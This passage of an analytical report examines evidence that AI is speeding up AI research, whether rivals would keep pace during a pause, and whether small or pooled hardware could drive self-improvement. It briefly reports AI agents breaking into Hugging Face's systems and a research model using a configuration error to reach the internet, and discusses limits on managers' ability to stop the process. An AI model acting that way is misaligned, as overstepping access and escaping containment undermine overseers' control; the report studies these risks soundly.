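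McCandlish may be right about the danger, but readers are left to trust METR, and there are some grounds for doing so. METR took no payment from Anthropic, though it did accept free use of the models. It disclosed that one team member had declined a job offer from the company, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. The evaluators were also surprised by a large acceleration without faster growth in compute, because research usually gets harder as it goes on. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, according to Mowshowitz. When people change their minds after seeing private data, that is some evidence about what the data contains. But METR says that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic's own researchers were unsure how to put it together.

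Anthropic is also about to sell shares to the public, which gives it reasons to look both careful and fast. Its willingness to publish the result is therefore weak evidence of whether the result is correct.

### Twelve times faster, or twice

Anthropic's employees give much larger estimates than METR does. In informal Slack polls, those who used the most capable internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive, double what they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR considers these answers very weak evidence. Employees put little effort into them, and a faster employee does not make the whole company faster by the same factor.

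METR had found similar problems when it reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. It concluded that the company's staff survey provided little evidence about the overall risk, because the sample was small, the answer options were coarse and the framing was poor. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". In a wider survey of AI use that METR published in May, respondents estimated that AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 in March 2026. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they knew of earlier studies in which people had overestimated how much AI helped them.

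Records of code avoid the problem of self-reporting, but the amount of code can overstate productivity. Anthropic reported that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, and said this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. The METR researcher Thomas Kwa used several standard economic models to estimate what the increase implies for research as a whole. Assuming that each new line of code is as good as an old one and no wordier, Kwa (2026) found that coding agents alone must have more than doubled a researcher's output. He notes that some of his colleagues disagree. The assumption about the code is doubtful, because writing extra lines takes an AI system almost no effort, so there is less reason to keep code short.

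A 12-fold gain for researchers and a twofold gain for the company could both be true. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, shows how. She works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the redacted evidence. Her argument has three steps:

1. Capability depends on training compute as well as on algorithms. Suppose each had contributed half of earlier progress. If compute keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms must improve three times as fast for total progress to double. Cotra uses a range of two to three times.
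2. Better algorithms require experimental compute as well as labour. If the two matter equally, labour has to grow by the square of the desired speed-up, which gives four to nine times.
3. Faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the gain has to be larger still after several months. Cotra suggests about tenfold, and stresses that this is very uncertain.

Her estimate is close to the polls' 12-fold figure, but the match depends heavily on the second step. If labour counted for only a third of research, roughly its share of the cost of training models, the necessary gain in labour would be the cube of the speed-up, or 8 to 27 times. If the true gain in labour were only fourfold, algorithms would improve twice as fast under Cotra's equal weights, and total progress would be 1.5 times as fast, which is still within METR's range. The polls therefore cannot confirm METR's estimate.

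The third step implies that AI's contribution must keep growing just to hold progress at twice its old speed, because Anthropic hires people at roughly the old rate. If its models stopped getting better at research, progress would slow towards its earlier pace. Cotra expects the opposite, because each generation of models has been more useful than the last. If the gains compound, she writes, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Mowshowitz says a naive extrapolation puts full RSI less than a year away.

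These forecasts assume that the loop is, or soon will be, above the threshold for self-sustaining acceleration, but a doubling of speed does not show this. METR looked for obstacles and saw no evidence that algorithms, compute or data would block further progress in the next 12 months. It has little confidence in this, because its understanding of the possible bottlenecks changed several times as it received more detail. It still regards even faster acceleration as a significant risk.

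### What the systems do without people

Most of the speed-up comes from researchers who use AI as an assistant. Anthropic's staff told METR that AI cannot yet make highly significant contributions by itself to the most important parts of model training, though they described "signs of life" that suggested it soon might.

Anthropic reported in its automation index in September 2026 that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development work, up from under 1% in February. People still supervise that work, and Anthropic's own models made the ratings. The share of work that Claude leads does not measure how much faster the work gets done. If that 26% took no time and the rest went no faster, the work as a whole would speed up by a factor of only about 1.35. So if the doubling is real and AI caused most of it, much of AI's help must go to the work that people still lead.

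The index rose so quickly that it could still be a useful warning. Mowshowitz quotes Benjamin Todd, who extrapolated it and predicted that Claude would lead Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and come close to fully automating it by the end of that year. But six months of growth is little to base such a forecast on, and human judgement may be the last part of the work to be automated.

OpenAI makes a comparable claim about its own systems. In September 2026 it announced that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", by which it meant a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still direct these systems and choose the research priorities. According to Help Net Security's account of the announcement, over half of the successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours had still needed a person to intervene. OpenAI says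 it is making strong progress towards an AI researcher by March 2028. Its measurements, like Anthropic's index, come from the company selling the product.

An independent test points to the same division of labour. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis et al., 2026) gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the questions behind two unpublished papers intended for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The agents did all the engineering, but the original researchers judged the results and rejected both. A check on one of the papers with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol gave a similar result. Two cases can't establish a failure rate, and the judges had their own ideas about how to answer the questions. Opus 4.8 is also older than the internal models in METR's data. But if agents can already handle the engineering and still produce research that experts reject, a company could get a large speed-up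 from AI while depending on people to decide what is worth doing.

### Whether managers can still stop it

People still direct the work, so managers can slow it by taking away the AI assistants or cutting their compute. OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some of their training in 2026. No METR publication describes a self-improvement loop that continued after somebody tried to stop it.

Managers also need to know when to stop, and the evidence on this is less reassuring. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for handling dangerous capabilities, includes a threshold for "dramatic" acceleration. According to Cotra's summary, the company meets the threshold when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest rate it sustained before AI contributed much to research, and AI is a plausible cause.

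In August, Anthropic's public risk report said that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less definite. Its central estimate was just under 2, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, though it considered a figure above 2 plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the private indicators and said that the public report "overall understates" the acceleration. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* also reports METR's judgement.

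A second document published on 5 November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its models of 15 July was low, but considers it plausible that Anthropic had crossed its early-warning threshold by then. Anthropic wrote in the prospectus for its share sale that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for dramatic acceleration. Cotra interprets METR's assessment to mean that Anthropic has already met it.

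A threshold of exactly 2 is hard to apply to a quantity measured so imprecisely. Even after months of access to internal data, METR's interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8. By the time the scores show a clear doubling, the company will have been working at that speed for some time, so if it relies on this warning it might act months too late. This is a weakness in the laboratories' control over their own pace, even though no machine has escaped that control. The problem would be worse if the acceleration were still growing, because each month of delay would then cover more progress than the last.

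Progress also showed no clear sign of slowing after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry on 12 September to slow the improvement of its models. METR's staff were still working inside Anthropic at the time, and METR's estimate for October was still about twice the historical rate. This is poor evidence that Amodei tried to slow Anthropic down and failed, because he was asking for a change across the industry and had not promised that Anthropic would slow down alone. The estimate could hardly have detected a slowdown by then anyway, because it rests mainly on a year of scores, and the models that finished training in September and October were products of earlier work.

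To verify a slowdown, an outsider would need to know how the company divides its compute. METR had planned to check how Anthropic splits it between improving capabilities and safety, but Anthropic dropped that check before METR had reached a conclusion. McCandlish has promised a report in the coming weeks with Anthropic's own analysis of its speed and its position relative to the threshold. The evidence so far suggests that the research process is faster and that managers could stop it, but Anthropic has not yet shown that it will slow down.

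## Whether progress would continue if the leading laboratories slowed down

A common argument holds that if Anthropic, OpenAI and their American rivals all slowed down together, another developer would catch up and continue towards self-improving AI without them. The reasons given are that other developers are only months behind, that the leaders' methods soon reach them, and that the computing power needed for any given capability falls every year. If this is right, even a long pause would delay self-improvement only by the leaders' lead.

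There is good evidence that followers can catch up quickly, but it is much less clear that they could keep that speed with no one ahead of them.

### How far behind the followers are

The American laboratories' closest followers are Chinese companies. Many of them publish their models' weights, so the gap between open-weight and closed models is a rough measure of the American lead. Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months between January and late May 2026, slightly more than the three months it had found for 2023 to 2025.

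Epoch's method favours open-weight models. For each day, Epoch took the best open-weight model and looked for the last date on which the best model in the world was not clearly better. It counted the two models as level if the open one came out ahead in at least 5% of comparisons made by resampling the benchmark scores. When Epoch required the open model's score to be strictly higher, the lag grew to six months. The average gap was 8 ECI points, about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which were released eight and a half months apart.

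Other tests show similar lags. The UK's AI Security Institute put the gap on cyber tasks at four to seven months, down from six to ten for most of 2025, according to NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page listed a lag of six to seven months for cyber capabilities and about seven for a test of reasoning about IKEA furniture assembly.

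Most of these figures probably make the followers look closer than they are. Epoch notes that open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, perhaps because their developers tune them harder to the public ones. *How far behind are open models*, a LessWrong analysis, estimates that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two. Some of that difference may arise because the testers used outside hosting companies, which can run an open model less well than its developer does. The leaders also keep their best models to themselves for months, so their real lead is longer than comparisons of released models show.

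Even with these corrections, the followers are probably no more than about a year behind.

### The falling cost of a known result

Chinese developers have stayed this close with far less hardware. At a summit in Beijing early in 2026, executives estimated that American computing infrastructure was 10 to 100 times the size of China's, according to The Decoder's *Chinese AI industry admits US remains ahead for now*. Chinese developers can keep up partly because repeating a result takes much less compute than achieving it for the first time.

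Estimates of how fast the compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls differ widely. Cunningham and colleagues use a figure of about threefold a year, and other estimates are nearer sixfold. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) estimates 16 to 60 times a year for "catch-up" progress, which is how much less compute followers need to match what a leader did a year earlier. The lower figures come closer to describing progress at the frontier, where a leader needs better methods to reach a new level of capability.

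Catching up is faster for two reasons. The first model to reach a new level usually costs more to train than necessary, because its developer did not yet know which ingredients mattered, and a follower can leave out those that did not. A follower can also train its model on the outputs of the stronger one, which is called distillation, so its own compute costs do not include the cost of training the stronger model. Neither saving helps a leader reach the next level.

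The rate also depends on which result is being matched. In Epoch's data, Google's Gemma 2 9B, published in June 2024, scores within about two points of the version of GPT-4 that OpenAI had released a year earlier, though its estimated training compute was about a fiftieth as large. That is near the top of MIRI's range. But the 700-fold saving on GPT-2 since 2019 averages only about 2.5-fold a year.

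A rough calculation suggests that the followers depend on these faster rates. A follower with a tenth of the leader's training compute can match the leader's model once the compute needed has fallen tenfold. That takes 25 months if the compute needed falls threefold a year and 15 months if it falls sixfold, but only 7 to 10 months at MIRI's rates, which is much closer to the measured lags. A tenth is also a plausible ratio for individual models. By Epoch's estimates, which are speculative for GPT-5, Kimi K2.5 from the Beijing company Moonshot AI used about an eleventh of GPT-5's training compute and came within two points of its score less than six months later.

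During a pause, more and more developers would have enough compute to match the leaders. If a model took 100 units of training compute, matching it a year later would take 33 units at threefold annual progress, 17 at sixfold, and between 2 and 6 at MIRI's rates. But a follower could not expect these rates to continue once it had caught up, because it would then have to find new methods itself, with less compute than the leaders had.

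### Copying or innovating

The main objection to the argument is that followers may be fast only because they have someone to follow. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* calls this "drafting", after cyclists who ride close behind another rider to escape the wind. Chinese developers can distil American models, adopt efficiency methods that American laboratories have already proved, or train on the same specialised data at a lower price. They can also read researchers' blog posts, and spies can steal secrets. ChinaTalk estimates that China is six to seven months behind the United States and would be 13 to 14 months behind without this help.

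Suppose a leader stops making progress for a year and a follower is four months behind. The follower closes the gap in four months, because it can copy what the leader has already done. For the other eight months it has only its own ideas. The table shows its progress, measured in months of work at the leader's old pace.

| Follower's own pace, compared with the leader's old pace | Follower's position after the one-year pause | Delay to the frontier |
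|---|---|---|
| None (it only copies) | Level with the leader | 12 months |
| A quarter | 2 months ahead | 10 months |
| Half | 4 months ahead | 8 months |
| The same (it innovates fully) | 8 months ahead | 4 months |

The last row is the only one where the pause delays progress by no more than the leader's lead. In that case, a second year of pause would not lengthen the delay. If the follower only copies, each extra month of pause delays the frontier by another month.

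No one has measured how fast the followers would progress without leaders to learn from. ChinaTalk's estimate suggests that learning from the leaders has roughly halved China's lag, but a developer that needed this help to get close might still progress quickly without it. Chinese developers' record so far gives some support both to that possibility and to the view that they would slow down.

The case for innovation rests on how many companies have succeeded. *China's AI blitz puts OpenAI and Anthropic in a 'death zone'* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that several Chinese developers released five models that approached the frontier in eight weeks of summer 2026. The analyst Poe Zhao told the newspaper that China now seems to have "a repeatable system" for producing them. Some of the methods are new. In *More 'DeepSeek moments' ahead*, the Chinese state newspaper Global Times points to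 GLM-5.2, a Zhipu AI model whose design cuts the computation per token by a factor of about 2.9 when the model handles a million tokens at once. Global Times argues that American limits on chip exports have pushed Chinese companies to find such savings.

Most of these advances make an existing capability cheaper. In one example from the Los Angeles Times, a complex task cost $0.03 with a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek and $3.15 with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. Such work is innovative, and rivals may well copy the method. But followers are already good at making known capabilities cheaper, so these advances are weak evidence that they could extend the frontier alone.

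There is also evidence of copying, though much of it comes from interested parties. On 8 September the FBI and two other American security agencies accused Chinese developers of extracting capabilities from American models through "aggressive, malicious and targeted" distillation, as reported in The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026). Several leading Chinese laboratories deny that distillation explains their progress. At the Beijing summit, Justin Lin, who led Alibaba's Qwen models, put the chance that a Chinese company would overtake OpenAI or Anthropic within three to five years at less than 20%. He was talking about leaders that keep advancing, so his estimate is a poor guide to what would happen if they paused, but the chip shortage that executives at the summit complained of would continue through a pause.

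Anthropic's behaviour suggests that its rivals could still learn from it. According to ETV Bharat, it redacted METR's evidence partly because the details could help other developers go faster. Commercial secrecy would also explain the redactions. But if Anthropic is right that the details could help, its rivals have not yet discovered everything that is speeding up its research, and they would progress more slowly without a leader to reveal it.

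Followers may depend less on leaders as the models they copy improve. A company that copies a model able to do AI research also gets a source of new ideas. It would still need experimental compute to test those ideas, but it could move down the table towards full innovation without hiring anyone. The timing of a pause therefore matters as much as its length. If the leaders stop before their models can do the important parts of research alone, followers can copy only assistants, whereas a later pause would leave followers with a way to continue if they can get access to the more capable models.

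### Slowing down without stopping

A complete halt is unlikely, and ChinaTalk considers two milder kinds of slowdown. In one, laboratories accept limits on their compute or on the use of AI to automate research. ChinaTalk expects that the United States would then lose a large part of its lead, but probably not all of it, because each further step in capability requires multiplying the compute used. If one ECI point takes about 15% more training compute, as estimated earlier, a laboratory that halved its compute would lose about five points, less than the average gap of eight in Epoch's data. But the loss would grow over time because the laboratory would also run fewer experiments.

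The other kind of slowdown delays the release of finished models for further safety tests but does not slow research. If drafting, or learning from released American models, gains Chinese developers six months, and American laboratories hold each model back for six months longer, those developers would wait about six months longer for each new model to learn from. The balance between the two countries might hardly change, and the real American lead could even grow.

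A release delay does not slow self-improvement inside the laboratories, which could go on using their unreleased models for research. ChinaTalk accepts that a delay does not slow capabilities. It reasonably concludes that the United States could regulate its own companies and keep more of its lead than many people expect, but a policy can preserve that lead while AI research accelerates everywhere.

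These calculations also assume that the leading companies pause together. If only one pauses, its American competitors can continue, and they are closer to it in capability than any Chinese developer.

### The pauses of 2026

Amodei's appeal of 12 September, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, treated the lead over China as the limit on any slowdown. Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, quotes his warning that Chinese projects "will pull ahead" if American companies slow down by more than their lead. He would be right if the Chinese projects innovated fully, as in the last row of the table. If they mostly copied, American companies could slow down for longer than their lead without losing it.

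Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research organisation GovAI, asked people in Washington how large a lead the United States would need in order to slow down, and none had a clear answer. She infers from current policy that they want the lead to be as large as possible. One way to widen it is to develop American AI faster, including through recursive self-improvement, which would defeat the purpose of slowing down.

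OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI supported Amodei's call, according to The Indian Express, while President Trump and Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, disagreed. Trump had told reporters in the summer that he did not want restrictions to leave the country second to China. His AI adviser David Sacks had made a similar argument, citing Kimi K3, a Moonshot model that briefly topped a coding leaderboard, as a reason the United States should not let excessive regulation slow it down. Sacks's argument holds only if Moonshot would have kept up its pace without American models to learn from.

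The companies paused some training in 2026, but only briefly and for security reasons. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company then paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and kept its largest planned run on hold while it did smaller-scale training and tests. OpenAI said that the new security standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", and that its new monitoring took about 20% as much compute as the work it monitored. It restarted the large run on 28 August. Anthropic also reported in August that it had paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks.

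In September, OpenAI again stopped training its most advanced models, after a research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. The company set teams of AI agents to look for other ways a model could get out, fixed the flaws they found, and resumed training on 1 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings* reports that the pause lasted 11 days.

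These pauses are a poor test of what followers would do. OpenAI's two pauses add up to 25 days, so a follower innovating at full speed could have gained at most 25 days on it. That is less than the difference between Epoch's two estimates of the lag from the same data. OpenAI also continued some of its work during the pauses, and METR's findings show that Anthropic, at least, kept making progress.

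Chinese developers do not seem to have gained ground. The Chinese model Kimi K3 ranked third in the world in July on an index from the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis. The Korea Times reports that by mid-September it had fallen to ninth, behind newer models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and SpaceXAI. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports later scores on the same index of 47 for the best Chinese model and 65 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. Artificial Analysis had changed its method in the meantime, which accounts for some of the gap. Tom's Hardware suggests that Chinese models could fall as much as nine months behind, compared with an estimate of three to six months in September.

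It gives two causes, which took effect at about the same time. American laboratories have made their models harder to distil, partly by hiding the reasoning the models write before answering. The US government has also tightened its rules on data centres elsewhere in Asia that rent advanced chips to Chinese companies, and Zhipu has reportedly postponed releases as a result. The first cause would support the view that followers depend on copying, while the second would show only that they need chips. Nobody can yet tell how much each contributed. In both cases, Chinese progress has depended on something that American companies supply. DeepSeek is trying to reduce its dependence on American chips by moving its software to chips made by the Chinese company Huawei.

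## Whether it could happen on small or pooled hardware

The American and Chinese developers all need thousands of advanced chips, so governments could slow them by restricting chips or inspecting data centres. Those measures would do much less if a small group could set off rapid self-improvement with a few computers, or with many small ones joined over the internet.

### A brain in a basement

Steven Byrnes's *Foom & Doom 1* (2025) makes the case for a few computers. Byrnes studies the brain as a guide to future AI. He defends an old and now unpopular scenario in which a "brain in a box in a basement" goes from unimpressive to superintelligent very quickly. By superintelligence he means AI that works things out much better and faster than people in essentially every field. His argument has five premises:

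1. Large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI behind ChatGPT and Claude, will never carry out a project such as founding and growing a company without human help.
2. A far more efficient learning method exists, because the human brain uses one.
3. A small group could find it.
4. Training a human-level system with this method would take very little hardware.
5. Once such a system did anything impressive, very little further research would make it superintelligent.

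Byrnes does not defend the first premise in this essay, and he admits that he could be wrong. The premise looks weaker than it did in 2025, because Claude now leads about a quarter of Anthropic's research work, though under supervision. If LLMs do become superintelligent, the companies with the largest data centres will probably build the first ones, and small projects on modest hardware will hardly matter.

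The case for the second premise is much stronger. The cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, has a similar structure throughout. Byrnes treats it as a single learning algorithm that starts out random and learns everything from vision to running a company. The design of the whole brain has to fit in the genome, and evolution had little time to change it after our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees. Yet people later invented farming, computers and rockets, which have no obvious connection with survival on the savannah. Byrnes concludes that intelligence has a fairly simple core, which neuroscientists have not yet found.

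Byrnes expects the discovery to come from researchers who try out ideas on toy models and publish the results. One objection is that companies have spent billions on AI, so someone should have found a better method already. Byrnes concedes that very profitable technologies rarely arrive in a late, sudden breakthrough, but he lists exceptions, including Bitcoin and wheels on suitcases. He also points out that the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem in mathematics, remains unsolved despite a million-dollar prize, and that its proof may still turn out to be short. These examples show that a simple idea can go undiscovered for a long time, but they give no reason to expect a small group to find this one before a large company does. Byrnes guesses that the new method is 5 to 25 years away.

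He guesses that one gaming GPU (the graphics chip in a home computer) could train a human-level system and run it at human speed. He bases this on his views about what the brain computes, set out in *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*. He expects training to take a thousandth of the compute used to train the LLMs of 2022. Training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so training the new system would take about 2 × 10²² FLOP. In practice he thinks researchers would use ten or so of Nvidia's H100 chips, which anyone can rent. Each performs about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second at its peak, so training on ten would take at least 23 days. Tens of thousands of groups around the world could afford that.

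Byrnes's last and most unusual premise is that 0 to 30 person-years of research would separate the first impressive system from superintelligence. By his reading, the same progress takes millions of person-years in *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario based on LLMs. LLMs became useful early because they imitate human writing. A brain-like system would have to build its understanding from nothing, as the game-playing program AlphaZero did when it learned Go by playing against itself. It would therefore look worthless until it could work things out for itself, and by then its developers would have solved nearly all the hard problems. They could then make it larger and faster, or run many copies. Byrnes expects the whole change to take two years at most and does not rule out that it could happen within a single training run.

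This would be rapid progress outside the laboratories' control, but self-improvement would contribute little to it. In Byrnes's account, people find the method and do most of the remaining work, and AI that does AI research only shortens an already short period. He reaches much the same conclusion as claim one without relying on its premise about recursive self-improvement.

### Whether the first version would be small

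Ryan Greenblatt, whose forecast of Anthropic's speed-up proved too low, disputes the fourth and fifth premises in a reply to the essay. He argues that new methods usually work badly at first, and that whoever has the most chips can make an inefficient version work by running it at a larger scale. He expects someone with a much bigger cluster to train a system that automates large parts of AI research more than a year before anyone can train a superintelligence on a gaming GPU. If the first working version needs 1,000 times as much compute as Byrnes's efficient one, its training run would be as large as GPT-4's, which is far beyond what a small group could manage.

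Byrnes replies that progress would be slow only if some problem took years to fix but still let the system do impressive things, and he cannot think of one. Researchers who got stuck could also consult some 100,000 papers on the details of the brain.

Greenblatt thinks efficiency would take years to achieve. He says a 30-page guide could explain the core of a modern LLM, but reaching today's models took many years of research. Byrnes has since replied that LLMs needed a long series of improvements because they depend on data and compute, a dependence that a brain-like system would not share. Byrnes may be right, but nobody has built such a system, and the history of AI mostly supports Greenblatt's view. Chess and Go programs took many years to pass through the range of human ability. Greenblatt estimates that even AlphaZero would have needed 30 to 300 times more compute to go from a skilled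 human's level to far above the best human's.

Greenblatt and Byrnes also disagree about whether imitation would help. Greenblatt expects developers to combine the new method with training on human text, which would make it useful sooner. In that case it might first appear as an improvement to existing LLMs, and the leading companies would notice. Byrnes asks his readers to imagine a woman who automatically repeats whatever she has heard others say in the same situation. He thinks the habit would hinder her understanding, and that it would hinder a brain-like AI in the same way. Greenblatt answers that LLMs already apply what they learn by imitation to new situations, and that people do something similar.

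Another commenter argues that evolution works in small steps that each have to be useful, so if the brain's method combines 20 innovations, researchers who had found half of them should already have something valuable, and the other half might take much more work. Byrnes replies that half of the innovations can help an animal and still do nothing an LLM cannot do. This explains why the early stages of the research might go unnoticed, but it does not show that the later ones would be quick.

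Greenblatt estimates about a 3% chance that a team with less computing power than 32 H100s goes from an unimpressive system to superintelligence in under two weeks, before any better-equipped group has built powerful AI. His estimate excludes the case where other groups deliberately hold back for a long period, which is when claim one matters most. A long pause by the leaders would raise the chance by giving small groups more time to find a new method, but nobody has estimated by how much.

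### Autoresearch on one GPU

Small groups can already automate some AI research with existing models. In March 2026 Andrej Karpathy, a founding employee of OpenAI who now works independently, released autoresearch, a small program in which an AI agent runs experiments on a single GPU. It works like this:

1. A person writes instructions for the agent in a plain text file, including what it must leave alone.
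2. The agent edits a file of about 630 lines of code that defines and trains a small language model. It can change anything in the file, including the model's design and the way it learns.
3. The program trains the new version for five minutes.
4. It then measures the loss, which is the average number of bits the model needs to predict each byte of text it has not seen before. A lower loss is better.
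5. If the loss has fallen, the agent keeps the change. Otherwise it undoes the change and tries another.

Karpathy left the agent running for two days, and it tried about 700 changes and found 20 that helped (Kahn, 2026, *‘The Karpathy Loop’*). Tobias Lütke, head of the e-commerce company Shopify, ran the program overnight on a model trained on his company's data and said that 37 experiments had improved the model's performance by 19%.

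Improvements to small models often disappear in larger ones, so Karpathy tested whether the changes his agent had made to a 12-layer model would also help a 24-layer one. According to gu-log's *Agents Can Tune Neural Nets Now?* (2026), they did, cutting the time needed to train the larger model to GPT-2's level from 2.02 hours to 1.80, or about 11%. In a second round, Karpathy reduced the time to 1.65 hours.

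The larger model is still tiny. Two hours of training on a machine with eight GPUs uses less than a hundred-thousandth of the compute used to train GPT-4. The results therefore show that the gains persist when depth is doubled once, but provide very little evidence about whether they would persist at the frontier. Five-minute runs could also mislead the agent, because a change that helps a model learn quickly at the start may hinder its learning later.

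Some critics said that Karpathy had rediscovered AutoML, older methods that automatically search for better model designs and settings. Kahn notes that those methods rely largely on random variation or evolutionary algorithms, while Karpathy's agent can read research papers and form hypotheses. Karpathy called one of the older methods "totally useless by comparison", because an LLM can write any code and learn from earlier experiments. In the second round, his agent added new components to the model as well as adjusting its settings. But Karpathy had told it to look for ideas in the volunteers' NanoGPT project, so people had already done much of the inventing.

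Autoresearch also falls short of recursive self-improvement, because the agent improves a different and much weaker model. Making that model 11% faster to train does not make the agent better at research. Recursive self-improvement would require training a better version of the LLM that runs the agent. Someone could run the agent at home with an open-weight model, but would need far more hardware to train that model's successor.

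Karpathy expects every leading laboratory to have many agents experiment on small models, then test the most promising ideas at larger and larger scales. A small group can do the first step but lacks the hardware for the later tests.

### Agents that rewrite their own code

Other systems change only part of themselves. An AI agent consists of a language model and a surrounding program that gives the model instructions, lets it use tools and controls what it does next. The Darwin Gödel Machine, which researchers at the University of British Columbia and the Japanese company Sakana AI presented in 2025, rewrites only the surrounding program. It keeps an archive of agents. In each round it picks one, has it propose and write a change to its own code, and tests the result on programming tasks. Versions that still work go into the archive, even if they score worse than the agents they came from,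 because a weak version may lead to a better one later.

Over 80 rounds, the best agent's score on SWE-bench, a test of fixing real software bugs, rose from 20% to 50%. The agents gave themselves better tools for viewing and editing files, and learned to generate several solutions and choose among them. The underlying model, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, stayed the same.

The Self-Taught Optimizer, an earlier system from 2023, used a language model to improve a short program that itself used the model to improve other programs. Results improved over successive rounds with GPT-4 but worsened with the weaker GPT-3.5, which suggests that the choice of model matters a lot. A small group can rewrite an agent's program cheaply because this requires no training. But the gains will stop once the program makes good use of the model's abilities, and further progress will then require a better model.

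### Discoveries that need scale

A small group might make up for its lack of hardware by finding better algorithms on small models. In 2025, Hans Gundlach and colleagues trained small models with and without the main innovations of the previous decade, and compared how the benefits changed with the amount of compute. They estimate that algorithmic efficiency has grown by a factor of about 1.5 a year at small scale and 2.5 at the frontier. Over ten years, those rates would multiply efficiency by about 58 at small scale and 9,500 at the frontier.

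Most of the difference comes from the transformer, the design behind nearly all of today's LLMs. Its advantage over the design it replaced, the LSTM, grows as developers use more compute. An agent that could only run five-minute experiments might find the transformer barely better and reject it. The leading companies would be much more likely to recognise such a discovery, even if a small group had the idea first.

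Byrnes instead argues from the same comparison that if LSTMs and transformers turn compute into performance at such different rates, the rates for today's LLMs can't be used to predict how much compute a new method would need. This is a fair point about future methods, but his argument requires one that helps small developers, and the transformer helps large developers most.

Progress at small scale can also be faster. The saving on GPT-2, a small model by current standards, has been about 2.5-fold a year. Volunteers and researchers have worked hard on that model, so small-scale progress may have been slow elsewhere partly because few people were trying. But if algorithmic progress depends on growing compute, as Cunningham and colleagues say it has in the past, a group that cannot buy more chips will slow down sooner than a large company.

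### Lambert's lossy self-improvement

Nathan Lambert, a language-model researcher, doubts that automated research will lead to a rapid take-off even in the largest laboratories. In *Lossy self-improvement* he says that recursive self-improvement requires a closed loop, larger gains in each round, and no loss of efficiency over time. He accepts that AI models are becoming central to their own development, but expects friction to undermine all three conditions.

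Progress is slowed partly because agents work best on a single measure, such as the loss in autoresearch. A lower loss does not always make a model more helpful to users, and good researchers have to make many ideas work together. Lambert says that over 90% of the difficulty in the last stage of training is gaining the final 1% to 3% of performance, especially without making the model worse at something else. He remembers similar excitement about AutoML during his doctorate, but AutoML never changed his job.

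Lambert also expects each additional agent to help less than the last. If a tenth of a project has to proceed one step at a time, even a thousand agents can't make the whole project more than ten times faster. Agents built on the same model also tend to have similar ideas, and someone has to give them useful work. He thinks many researchers can manage three or four agents, but few could come up with 300 tasks a day.

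An experiment with autoresearch gives this some support. The agent reached the same result about eight times as fast with 16 GPUs as with one, so it used about twice as much computing. This is only one comparison, but it shows the kind of loss Lambert describes.

Lambert's last source of friction is competition for resources inside a company, where managers decide which projects get billions of dollars' worth of compute. A small group would largely avoid this problem, and with few GPUs it would have fewer agents to coordinate. But its automated research would still be narrow, and it would have fewer experienced people to judge which results matter. On Lambert's argument, small groups would have a few organisational advantages, but none that would make up for their lack of compute.

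He wrote the essay in March 2026, before METR found that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed. That finding is consistent with his prediction that progress would be rapid for a year and the friction would show later.

### Pooled training over the internet

If small machines are too weak alone, their owners could combine them. The main obstacle is communication. In the simplest form of distributed training, every machine holds a copy of the model and works on different data. After each step, the machines average their updates so that all the copies stay identical. For a model with 10 billion parameters, at two bytes each, every machine sends about 20 gigabytes per step. That would take 0.4 seconds over a data-centre link of 400 gigabits per second, but almost 27 minutes over a home connection that uploads 100 megabits per second.

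DiLoCo, a method Google DeepMind published in 2023, avoids most of this traffic. Each machine trains its own copy for several hundred steps, then sends only the total change. The method combines these changes, updates the shared model, and sends it back for another round. With 500 steps between exchanges, the machines communicate 500 times less often. If each step takes ten seconds, they work for about 83 minutes and then spend 27 minutes uploading, which is tolerable. Later methods also compress the changes before sending them.

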